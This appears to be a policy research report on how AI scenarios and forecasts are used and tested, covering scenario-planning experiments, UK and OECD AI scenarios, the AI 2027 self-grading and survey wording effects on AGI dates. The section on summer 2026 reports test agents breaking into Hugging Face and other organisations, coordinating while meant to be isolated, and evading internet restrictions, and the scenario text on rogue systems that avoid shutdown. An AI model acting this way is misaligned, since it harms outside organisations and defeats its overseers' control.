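Stories can lead people to raise their probability estimates for every future at once. Suppose a labour ministry official wants to predict what will happen to vacancies for junior office staff by 2030. He divides the possibilities into four outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, and estimates the probability of each. He then reads a persuasive story about each outcome and estimates its probability again without looking at his other answers. The figures in this invented example are percentages.

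| Change in vacancies | Before the stories | After the stories | Rescaled to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Fall of less than a fifth | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Fall of between a fifth and a half | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Fall of more than half | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **150** | **100** |

His new estimates add up to 150 percent, so they can't all be right. If each outcome would cost the ministry £100 million to deal with, it will spend £100 million whatever happens, but a budget based on his estimates would put the expected cost at £150 million.

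He can correct the total by dividing each estimate by 1.5, as in the last column. The probability of his original favourite drops from 40 to 30 percent, while the probability of a fall of at least a fifth, which triggers the expansion of the retraining scheme, rises from 40 to 50 percent. The stories have helped him if he was overconfident to begin with, but if his first estimates were good, the stories have made them worse, even after rescaling.

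Derbyshire and colleagues doubt Schoemaker's explanation. They did not get his result in a similar experiment, and they count the field studies by Phadnis and colleagues as further evidence against the explanation. The field studies are weaker evidence on this point than Derbyshire and colleagues suggest, because participants read finished scenarios instead of writing their own and stated how confident they were in a recommendation, not how probable each future was.

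### Experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The agencies chose the participants for their knowledge of the region. The participants included heads of freight companies, transport executives at large firms and government planners.

Before seeing any scenarios, the experts filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of shippers, carriers and planners similar across scenarios. The experts read their scenario at home and discussed it in a group. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The experts filled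 in the questionnaire again, heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios, and filled it in a third time.

At an ocean port with 15 possible investments, the experts changed 198 of their 285 judgments between the first questionnaire and the last. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent, because increases and decreases cancelled out. At a state transport department with 16 possible investments, the experts there changed 55 percent of their judgments, and their overall confidence also stayed about the same.

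Reading a single scenario also tended to move experts' opinions of an investment towards their group's judgment of its usefulness in that scenario. At the port, 47 percent of the judgments that changed after one scenario became more favourable to the investment. That share was 63 percent for investments the expert's group had judged useful in its scenario and 31 percent for those it had judged wasteful.

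These findings show that scenarios can change experts' minds about real projects, which the student experiments could not show. But experts read different scenarios by chance, so chance also influenced their advice about roads or rail lines that people would use for decades. A minister who reads only *AI 2027*, or a health department that drops the scenarios with slow AI progress, could be influenced in the same way. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because each expert's own vote helped decide whether the group counted an investment as useful. The group discussion may also have persuaded people as much as the scenario did.

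The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, produced the most encouraging result. There, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The strategies ranged from the least flexible, which committed the agency to specific projects, to the most flexible, which set money aside for that type of infrastructure without choosing any projects. The table shows the share of choices for each strategy before the workshop and after the experts had considered several scenarios.

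| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| 3 | 12 percent | 23 percent |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7 percent | 11 percent |

The shift was towards plans like the ministry's staged retraining scheme, though the experts still chose the least flexible strategy half the time. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the experts may have thought American roads and bridges were in such poor condition that they needed immediate investment whichever scenario came true.

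There are several reasons to be cautious about this shift. The agencies wanted advice from everyone, so there was no control group. The questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, so the experts could have guessed what the workshop was supposed to teach them. The 351 answers came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent answers. Flexibility is also not always an advantage, since a ministry that keeps its options open too long may never train anyone.

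### Why the results differ

The researchers measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence in single figures. Meissner and Wulf measured framing bias and people's opinion of their own decisions. Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in recommendations. The same person could therefore become less confident by one experiment's measure and more confident by another's. The official in the invented example might widen his range for the number of vacancies and become more certain that the ministry should adopt the staged scheme, because the scheme copes with the whole range. Both changes would be sensible.

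Familiarity with the task probably matters too. Few psychology undergraduates have thought about Chicago's murder rate fifty years from now, so a scenario may be almost all they have to go on, whereas a freight executive has a career's worth of reasons for her opinion. In the port study, experts changed 71 percent of their judgments after reading one scenario, but only 37 percent of the judgments they had been certain about. The pattern was similar at the state department. Some of those experts may have been right to keep their opinions, but an organisation that wants to challenge its most confident managers may find that a one-day workshop mainly influences everyone else.

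The person who runs the workshop can also affect the result. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports a series of studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Showing them realistic but one-sided views of the business environment beforehand could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. Two teams using the same method could therefore develop different scenarios if one facilitator opened with a story about mass redundancies and the other with one about new medicines. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning reduces such biases is mixed.

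There is better evidence that past success makes managers reluctant to change strategy than that scenario exercises correct this. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a study by Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), who first used company archives to examine why firms keep an old strategy after their industry has changed radically. They then ran an experiment in which all participants had the same task, but half saw records of good past performance and half saw records of bad performance. Those who saw the good record were less willing to change course. Managers do seem to need something that makes them question what has worked so far, but it is still uncertain how well scenarios do this.

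### Use of the UK scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which wrote the UK scenarios, makes the strongest public claims about them. It says that departments have widely used its 2023 set to stress-test policies and explore the impacts of AI, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is good evidence that officials wanted them, since requesting them was voluntary. But in both statements, the office names no policy that a department changed as a result. The health department's work with three of the 2026 scenarios is a more specific example, but the published description of that work doesn't include a changed decision either.

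Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six actions the office recommends to departments. These include asking how policymakers and citizens in other countries would read the scenarios, and whether officials' own proposals would make some of the scenarios more likely. The second question partly makes up for the decision to leave UK policy out of the narratives. The list shows how the office hopes officials will use the scenarios, but it isn't evidence that they use them this way.

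To document a change in policy, a department would have to keep a draft from before the exercise, a record of the weakness found during the exercise, and the revised policy. For example, the labour ministry might have a March draft that proposes retraining office workers only to supervise AI, April minutes noting that this fails in the Transformation Economy scenario, and a June version that adds nursing courses. Even then, someone would have to rule out other causes, such as a minister's recent promise to recruit more nurses.

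Good scenarios can still fail to influence policy. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and found that scenarios may have no effect if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the people who matter, have no proper place in the organisation or ignore how its institutions work. The Government Office for Science has tried to avoid some of these problems by encouraging departments to write versions for their own policy areas and offering them help from its foresight team. The office cannot control whether a department sets aside time for the exercise or gives anyone the job of acting on it.

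### A stress test for university rules

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) describes a more measurable kind of stress test. In an ordinary one, people discuss how a policy might perform, and another group might reach a different conclusion. Poudyal, a researcher at Charles Darwin University in Australia, instead checks how an institution's published rules apply to a series of increasingly capable AI systems, and records the point at which the rules no longer provide an answer.

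Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules in July 2026, before scoring anything. The 15 scenarios are in five groups of three. In the first scenario of each group, the AI helps a person who stays in control. In the second, it carries out a limited task for someone who sets the goal and checks the result. In the third, it acts largely on its own. In the group about representing a student, for example, AI assists the student privately in a lecture, then attends in the student's place, then speaks for the student in an appeal.

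For each university and scenario, Poudyal scored the documents from 0 to 3 on six questions:

- Do they recognise the situation?
- Do they give somebody the authority to decide, with criteria?
- Are they consistent with one another?
- Do they set out a procedure that the person affected can follow?
- Do they protect the rights at stake?
- Do they provide for the rules to change as AI changes?

The scores are not averaged. A university could score 3 on five questions and 1 on authority, for an average of 2.7, and still fail, because nobody would have clear power to decide the case. To pass, the documents must either settle the case or give a named person the criteria and procedure to settle it, with a way to have the decision reviewed.

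The universities' rules passed in 20 of the 75 cases. The table shows how many of the five universities passed in each scenario.

| Subject | AI assists | AI does a set task | AI acts largely alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed work | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Representing a student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group work | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with a lasting memory of the student | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 25** | **16** | **4** | **0** |

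Assessed work is the exception to the general decline. More universities had complete rules for AI that produces an assignment than for AI that helps a student draft one, probably because a rule about work that isn't the student's own is easier to write than one about how much help is too much.

The most useful finding is that in 50 of the 75 cases, the documents named somebody responsible only in general terms, without adequate criteria or a procedure. A student told to "ask your lecturer" doesn't know what the lecturer will base the decision on or how to challenge it. Poudyal found no case in which the rules directly contradicted each other. These universities would therefore gain more from saying who decides, and how, than from publishing another list of principles about AI.

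The test has clear limits, most of which Poudyal acknowledges. One person wrote the scenarios, scored all the cases and checked the scores, so another researcher might get different results. Internal procedures may fill some of the gaps in the public documents. The scoring is also strict about novel situations. All five universities failed the scenario in which a student lets an AI agent complete a whole semester's work, although a dean could probably deal with that under ordinary misconduct rules.

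The labour ministry could use the same method for benefit claims. AI might first draft a letter for a clerk, then propose a decision for the clerk to check, and finally decide claims alone. The ministry would learn which situations its rules don't cover, and if it revised the rules and repeated the test, it could see whether they covered more cases. It would still not know whether claimants received better decisions, or whether officials who had only read the rules carefully would have found the same gaps.

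### A study that could settle the question

Derbyshire and colleagues think the best study would be an experiment in a real company running a scenario exercise, followed by similar experiments in several others. Ideally, the researchers would choose participants at random, so that the results apply to other managers, and also assign them at random to take part in the exercise or not. No experiment on scenario planning has done both. One obstacle is that managers in the same company talk to one another, so those who didn't take part would soon hear about the exercise.

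A government could reduce this problem by assigning whole teams from different departments and local authorities. Each team would first submit a draft plan for dealing with AI. A lottery would then send half the teams to a one-day scenario workshop, while officials from elsewhere spend the day criticising the other teams' plans. The second group needs a demanding alternative because almost any plan will improve if people spend another day on it. All the teams would then submit revised plans and a budget.

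Assessors who don't know which teams used scenarios would test the revised plans against futures that did not appear in the workshop. Using the same futures would give the scenario teams an unfair advantage, because they would have already considered them. The assessors would also compare budgets, since a team can protect itself against every future by asking for more money. Two years later, researchers would check whether ministers had adopted the changes and whether anyone had acted on the triggers.

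The number of teams needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 30 percent of the teams without scenarios fix the most serious weakness in their drafts. The study would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent with scenarios, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a rise to 45 percent would take about 160 teams in each group, which would probably require several countries to take part.

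With enough teams, a third group could receive the same scenarios with a probability for each. If those teams ignored the unlikely scenarios and wrote plans that failed in them, that would strongly support planners who leave probabilities out. If they spent less money and their plans held up as well as the other teams' plans, the ministry should ask its forecasters for probabilities.

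## How published AI scenarios compare with events so far

Anyone can already compare the published scenarios with what has happened since they were written, whereas an experiment with dozens of government teams would take years. The right test depends on what the authors claimed. Scenarios published without probabilities fail if events fall outside the range they describe or if they leave out something that turns out to matter, while a forecast fails if events contradict its dates. A forecaster's odds have to be judged over many forecasts.

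A very wide range of scenarios makes the range test easy to pass. The OECD scenarios run from a plateau to superintelligence, so they cover almost any pace of progress, and the OECD team deserves little credit if events stay within them. Scenarios that date every event can turn out wrong within months.

Most of the published scenarios describe 2030, so in late 2026 we can check only the early part of each path. Even that is difficult with the UK's 2026 set. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows only after 2028, and in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive systems appear from 2029. A department tracking AI capability in 2026 and 2027 could therefore see much the same thing under any of these four scenarios.

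Officials would learn more from AI adoption rates. The Government Office for Science reports that about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. By 2030, around half of businesses have adopted AI in the Augmented Growth scenario, and most businesses use it in the Transformation Economy scenario. Officials could check each year which of those figures the country was approaching.

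### The UK set of 2023 and its replacement

The UK Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios in 2023, when the leading AI systems were chatbots. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the public did not see it until April 2025. Fourteen months later, the office replaced it with a new edition, which includes an annex matching each old scenario with its closest successor.

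| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1; firms find new uses for existing systems even though progress slows |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; more attention to the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because mass job losses require many firms to use AI |
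| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | No direct successor | Its themes move to Take-Off, and Augmented Growth takes its place |

The office says it lowered Open Frontier's capability score to turn the scenario into one where progress slows. The lower score doesn't mean that the office now expects weaker AI, because even a score of 1 now means systems well beyond those of 2026. The lowest expectation rose between the two editions, though someone who compared only the scores could easily conclude that expectations had fallen.

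AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario with the least AI progress, has matched events least well so far. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* summarises it as a future in which AI improves more slowly than many people expected and disappointed investors look for the next big development. Instead, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the most advanced capabilities take longer to develop. Investors could still lose patience before 2030, and the Slow Burn scenario includes a market correction in 2028. But a department that kept AI Disappoints as its cautious case would probably be planning for weaker systems than its staff already use.

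Parts of Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the office's scenario for the top of the range, had partly happened by 2026. In the scenario, highly capable general systems spread rapidly through the economy and people's lives, and one may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, though firms adopted AI more slowly than individuals did. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. This was a mild version of the evaluation problem, since the system could do longer tasks than the tests contained.

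The office also says that AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision and that AI outperforms experts in some fields, which goes well beyond the chatbots of 2023. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The 2023 set of scenarios still passes the range test, because two of them had the highest possible score for capability, but events have moved towards one end of the range.

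The 2023 scenarios were better than the 2026 ones in one respect, because they included a future in which AI is extremely capable but people make little use of it. That scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The Government Office for Science merged it with the Knife's Edge scenario because both concerned AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend. That was a sensible reason, but the merger removed the only scenario with this combination among those whose 2023 scores the office lists in full. The labour ministry official with the retraining budget would have found it useful.

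The new edition is already becoming outdated too. The office reports that the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, a 180-fold increase, or one doubling about every three months. Yet the office still writes in its evidence annex that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, which would have raised the horizon from 4 minutes to only about 40. Two data points give only a rough estimate of the trend, and the seven-month figure covers a longer period and many kinds of task. But a department that extended the slower trend from 2024 would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of 18 within two years.

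At least in programming, AI may also have come close to the lowest level of capability in the office's scenarios for 2030. At that level, according to the office's annex on capability, AI can complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. In May 2026, a month before the office published, METR added a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. That model might fail half of such tasks, however, and the office expects more dependable performance.

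### Whether AI could still plateau

In the OECD team's lowest class of scenario, progress stalls at roughly the level of October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues illustrated the classes with task lengths for several abilities besides software. The figures below are for tasks that AI completes at least half the time.

| Ability | Measured in 2025 | Stalled, 2030 | Slowed, 2030 | Continued, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
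| Software engineering | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Mathematics | 1 hour 59 minutes | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month |
| Driving without human help | 1 hour 33 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |

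Each day in this table means 24 hours of work, not a working day, because Hobbs and his colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. The 24 days for software therefore come to about 580 hours, which would take someone working 40 hours a week more than three months. The written scenario, however, describes projects that take roughly a month. A ministry deciding which jobs were at risk could get quite different answers from the table and the text.

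The plateau has not happened in software engineering. The 12-hour horizon in February 2026 was three times the limit in the stalled class. Only a small part of the increase comes from a change in the test, because METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 137 to 214 minutes when it revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Even from that higher starting point, the OECD team's fastest curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, would not have reached 12 hours until about July 2026.

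Progress in software has therefore been faster than every curve the team drew, though the accelerated class has no upper limit. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came only 3 percent faster. A minister who saw the curves in a chart would probably mistake them for forecasts.

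AI progress in mathematics has not stalled either. Hobbs and colleagues reported that AI solved 2 percent of the problems on FrontierMath, a test at university level and above, in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98 percent for its model on the hardest tier. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and a test score doesn't translate into a task length, but the increase is too large to fit a plateau.

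It is too early to tell whether AI driving has plateaued or is still improving at its earlier rate. The stalled class allows every ability to double once before it stops, and the measured doubling time for driving was 20 months. At that rate, AI would not pass the limit until about the spring of 2027.

The plateau scenario also remains possible for abilities that nobody measures by task length. In June 2026 the UK office wrote that AI systems had no natural way to keep learning from experience after release, and that hardware limits and a lack of data were holding back general-purpose robots. Once the OECD updates its ratings, its nine indicators could show whether these abilities have improved.

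One variant of the stalled class, Simple AI Agents, matches events better than the main version. In this variant, general progress largely stops, but developers make agents better at monitoring their own work, and the agents handle more complex tasks in fields with plenty of training data, such as software. That fits a world where AI is much better at programming than in 2025 but no better at remembering or handling objects. The fit is loose because AI has also improved at mathematics, and the OECD team did not say how long the variant's software tasks would be.

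Progress could still stop later, at a higher level, so a planner who wants a cautious scenario should start the plateau in late 2026 instead of 2025. For the labour ministry, this would be a future in which AI does long technical tasks but doesn't learn on the job and can't lift a patient. Programmers would then need help but nurses would not, a difference that would not have been visible with the original plateau.

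### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group later revised that figure upward.

A percentage like this depends heavily on the method. Suppose a forecaster expects a measurement to rise from 10 to 80 in a year, and it rises to 40. It doubled twice instead of three times, which is 67 percent of the predicted pace. But it gained 30 points instead of 70, which is 43 percent of the predicted increase, and it ended at 50 percent of the predicted level. Counting doublings makes the most sense for something that grows by doubling, as time horizons have. An average over several measurements also depends on which ones the grader includes, and some predicted events, such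 as the theft of an AI model or a change in public opinion, have no pace to measure.

The grade's implications for later dates depend on the reason for the delay. In the story, OpenBrain's systems are far ahead of its researchers by the autumn of 2027, about 30 months after publication. If progress always ran at 65 percent of the story's pace, reaching that point would take 46 months, until early 2029. If progress was slow only for the rest of 2025 and then matched the story's pace, the delay would be about three months. The upward revision makes a short delay more likely, but a long one is still possible because the story's pace increases greatly once AI takes over research.

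There is some evidence on that later part. METR's finding that AI was speeding up development at Anthropic supports the mechanism that drives the story. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months, much shorter than the seven months the OECD team used. But human researchers still directed the work at Anthropic, whereas in the story AI eventually replaces them.

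If Naam is right that time horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than METR's tests suggest, a grade based on those tests makes the scenario look more accurate than it was. Kokotajlo also adopted a later date during 2025. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it makes the record harder to judge because readers must decide whether to grade the original scenario or his latest opinion.

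The biggest weakness is that the authors graded their own predictions. They decided which statements counted as predictions and how to read the vague ones, and their reputations depended on the answer. They did not just give themselves full marks, since they reported an unflattering 65 percent, and they know better than anyone what they meant. But two independent graders could make the result much more convincing by agreeing on a list of predictions before looking at the evidence, scoring it separately and publishing every disagreement.

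Even a perfect score for 2025 would be weak evidence about 2027. Most of the first-year predictions extended trends that were already visible, and forecasters with very different views of superintelligence could have made them. The 2025 results also don't test the part of the scenario that matters most to governments, which begins when AI research no longer needs people.

### Agents that attacked real companies

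The events of summer 2026 are a good test of whether the scenarios left out something important. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

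Other agents had done something similar earlier. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered three real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

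The UK office published its scenarios in June, before either company had disclosed these incidents, and one of them, Open Frontier, resembled what happened. In that scenario, operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, for example when one agent's failure spreads to others. The rogue systems then coordinate vast numbers of copies of themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A department that had taken this scenario seriously would have been less surprised when hundreds of agents attacked a company together.

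But the scenario places the danger in models that anyone can download, while the agents of 2026 belonged to two of the leading developers, which were testing them at the time. An official guided by the scenario would have watched criminals and open models. The office suggested planning for safety checks that fail, but did not describe a check that itself causes the harm.

The pauses are harder to find in the UK set. In Take-Off, the developers dismiss warnings about their leading system because they are in a race, which is the opposite of what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Augmented Growth is closer, since dangerous incidents lead to better technical safety and cooperation between allies. But it mentions them only as background, so a department can't use it to plan for the weeks after an incident.

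Hobbs and colleagues allow that policy might deliberately slow or stall AI development. They do not discuss incidents of this kind, and in 2026 the companies acted before any government required it. The nearest match to the pauses is the ending of *AI 2027* in which a company slows down after its systems show signs of having their own goals. The company does so in autumn 2027, so the first real pauses came about a year earlier than in the story, even though its authors thought progress in 2025 had been slower than they predicted. The real pauses were also much smaller than the slowdown in the story, and the agents did not need long-term goals of their own to do damage.

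Games anticipated some events better than the written scenarios did, and others worse. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, officials had already faced an attack by AI agents that nobody controlled. In Intelligence Rising, however, no team delayed deployment over safety concerns. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described a real company doing something similar to what those players refused to do. The model was far less powerful than the AI at the end of the game, but the decision adds to doubts that players in their last turn behave as real companies would.

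Planners can add the missing case without writing a new set of scenarios. The tax authority, for example, could suppose that its supplier withdraws the newest model for six weeks in the middle of tax season, after an incident during testing. That case does not depend on how capable AI will be in 2030. The authority would find out whether its sixty remaining programmers could keep the old code running, and whether its contract requires the supplier to offer an older model in the meantime.

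## Do shared terms change forecasts and policy?

An agreed meaning for "day" would have stopped readers of the OECD scenarios from mistaking 24 days of unbroken work for 24 working days. Many people in AI policy similarly argue that if everyone meant the same thing by "AGI" or "transformative AI", forecasts would move closer together and officials would make better decisions. Surveys provide good evidence on how wording affects forecasts. The evidence on decisions is much more limited and comes mainly from laws, company policies and diplomacy.

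### How far wording moves a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey used two versions of a question about when machines would overtake people at all work. In one, 1,714 researchers were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its strict sense, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the other, 774 were asked about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. Both groups had instructions to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

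The combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but an even chance of full automation only by 2116. If machines can do every task, they can do all the tasks of a surgeon or a shop assistant, and so can do both jobs. Full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by that year.

The survey has run four times, with a similar result each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round. It calls the questions "logically similar" and reports forecasts of 45 and 122 years. The research group AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

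| Survey taken in | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

For comparison, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed what most people thought AI could do. The difference between the answers to the two questions in 2023 was five times as large.

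Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, researchers were asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made complete automation seem harder. Some researchers may also have counted physical work only if the question used the word "occupation", or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to.

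The assumption about disruption is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The group asked about full automation gave it a 10 percent chance by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116, which suggests perhaps 15 to 20 percent by 2047. The other group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047. To explain the difference alone, disruption would have to prevent or delay automation in more than half of the futures in which automation would otherwise have happened by 2047, and few AI researchers are likely to expect that.

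Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Half the researchers named the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, although the definition was identical. The survey team gave both sets of answers equal weight because nobody knows which method is more accurate.

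Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst also has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers see an even chance of HLMI by 2035, 2045 and 2100. The middle date is 2045. But if they put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 80, 50 and 5 percent, the average is only 45 percent, so an analyst who averages probabilities, as Grace and her colleagues did, will report a date after 2045.

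A labour ministry could therefore find support for very different retraining budgets in the same survey. It would also be relying on old opinions, because according to Portfolio, researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, before GPT-5 existed. The team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals where it found people to invite.

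Specialists can also misread the definitions. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation in this survey "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the researchers surveyed were told to disregard deployment. When they discuss the 69-year gap, they define HLMI as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a weaker definition from another survey. A minister who relied on their account would think the gap measured how long society takes to adopt a finished technology. Their report has a chapter on the confusion that definitions cause, so the mistake shows that publishing a definition does little to stop people from misstating it when they summarise it.

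Their claim that the direction of change is more reliable than the dates is better supported. Between 2022 and 2024 both dates moved earlier, by 18 years for HLMI and 66 for full automation. Asking the same question repeatedly is useful even if nobody knows why the wording produces the date it does, just as a scale that always reads three kilos too heavy can still show weight loss.

### AGI on two forecasting platforms

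The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, both publish forecast dates for AGI. In spring 2026, the Institute asked its panel when companies would be able to buy an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system had to cost no more than five times as much as paying people for the same work. The median expert expected such a system in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

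Metaculus has two main questions about when general AI will arrive. For its "first general AI system", one system has to assemble a model car from a kit, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve hard programming problems and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. The easier "weakly general" system needs no robot, but has to master an old video game and do well at school mathematics, among other things. In July 2026, Metaculus showed median dates of October 2032 for the general system and August 2028 for the weakly general one. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's AGI date was around 2070 in 2020, and warn that its criteria set a lower bar than many other definitions.

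The institute's dates, including 2050, also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert thought there was a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50 percent only when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5 percent (50/80). That is halfway between the experts' dates for 50 and 75 percent, at about 2057, so the difference from Metaculus is closer to 25 years than to 18.

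Much of this difference probably comes from Metaculus' easier tests, but neither definition is easier in every respect. A system that did every desk job brilliantly but could not use hand tools would count as AGI under the institute's definition and fail the Metaculus tests. A laboratory prototype that passed all the Metaculus tests would not meet the institute's definition until somebody sold it at an acceptable price and most of the panel agreed that it qualified.

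The AI Impacts survey gives an even better reason not to attribute every difference between forecasts to definitions. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The institute's definition is much easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and lets AI cost five times as much as people. HLMI should therefore arrive later, but AI Impacts reported 2042 and the institute 2050. Requiring a product to be on sale and a panel to agree might add a few years to the institute's date, but the two surveys also asked different people at different times.

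Wording can be inconsistent even within one organisation. A footnote in the institute's summary gives AGI a different threshold, dating it to the year a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Matching the best person at a task is harder than outperforming nine people in ten, so somebody who read only the footnote would misunderstand which milestone the experts' dates refer to.

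Still, both sets of criteria allow people to check a claim. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, hinted that the company's model Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. An evaluator can't test that hint without a definition. Under the institute's definition, she could ask for the model's results on accountants' and lawyers' work, and for the price. Under Metaculus' definition, she could check whether it can assemble a model car.

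### The disagreement that remains

People given the same definition of AGI still disagree about when it will arrive. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent said AGI already existed. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five, while 3.9 percent thought nobody could build it.

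The researchers disagreed about present AI even though most of them could try the same commercial systems. Some of this disagreement is still about words, because "a wide range" may mean twenty kinds of task to one researcher and two thousand to another. But they also disagreed about the technology. Just over half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. Only research can settle whether current methods are sufficient, so a better definition of AGI would not end that disagreement.

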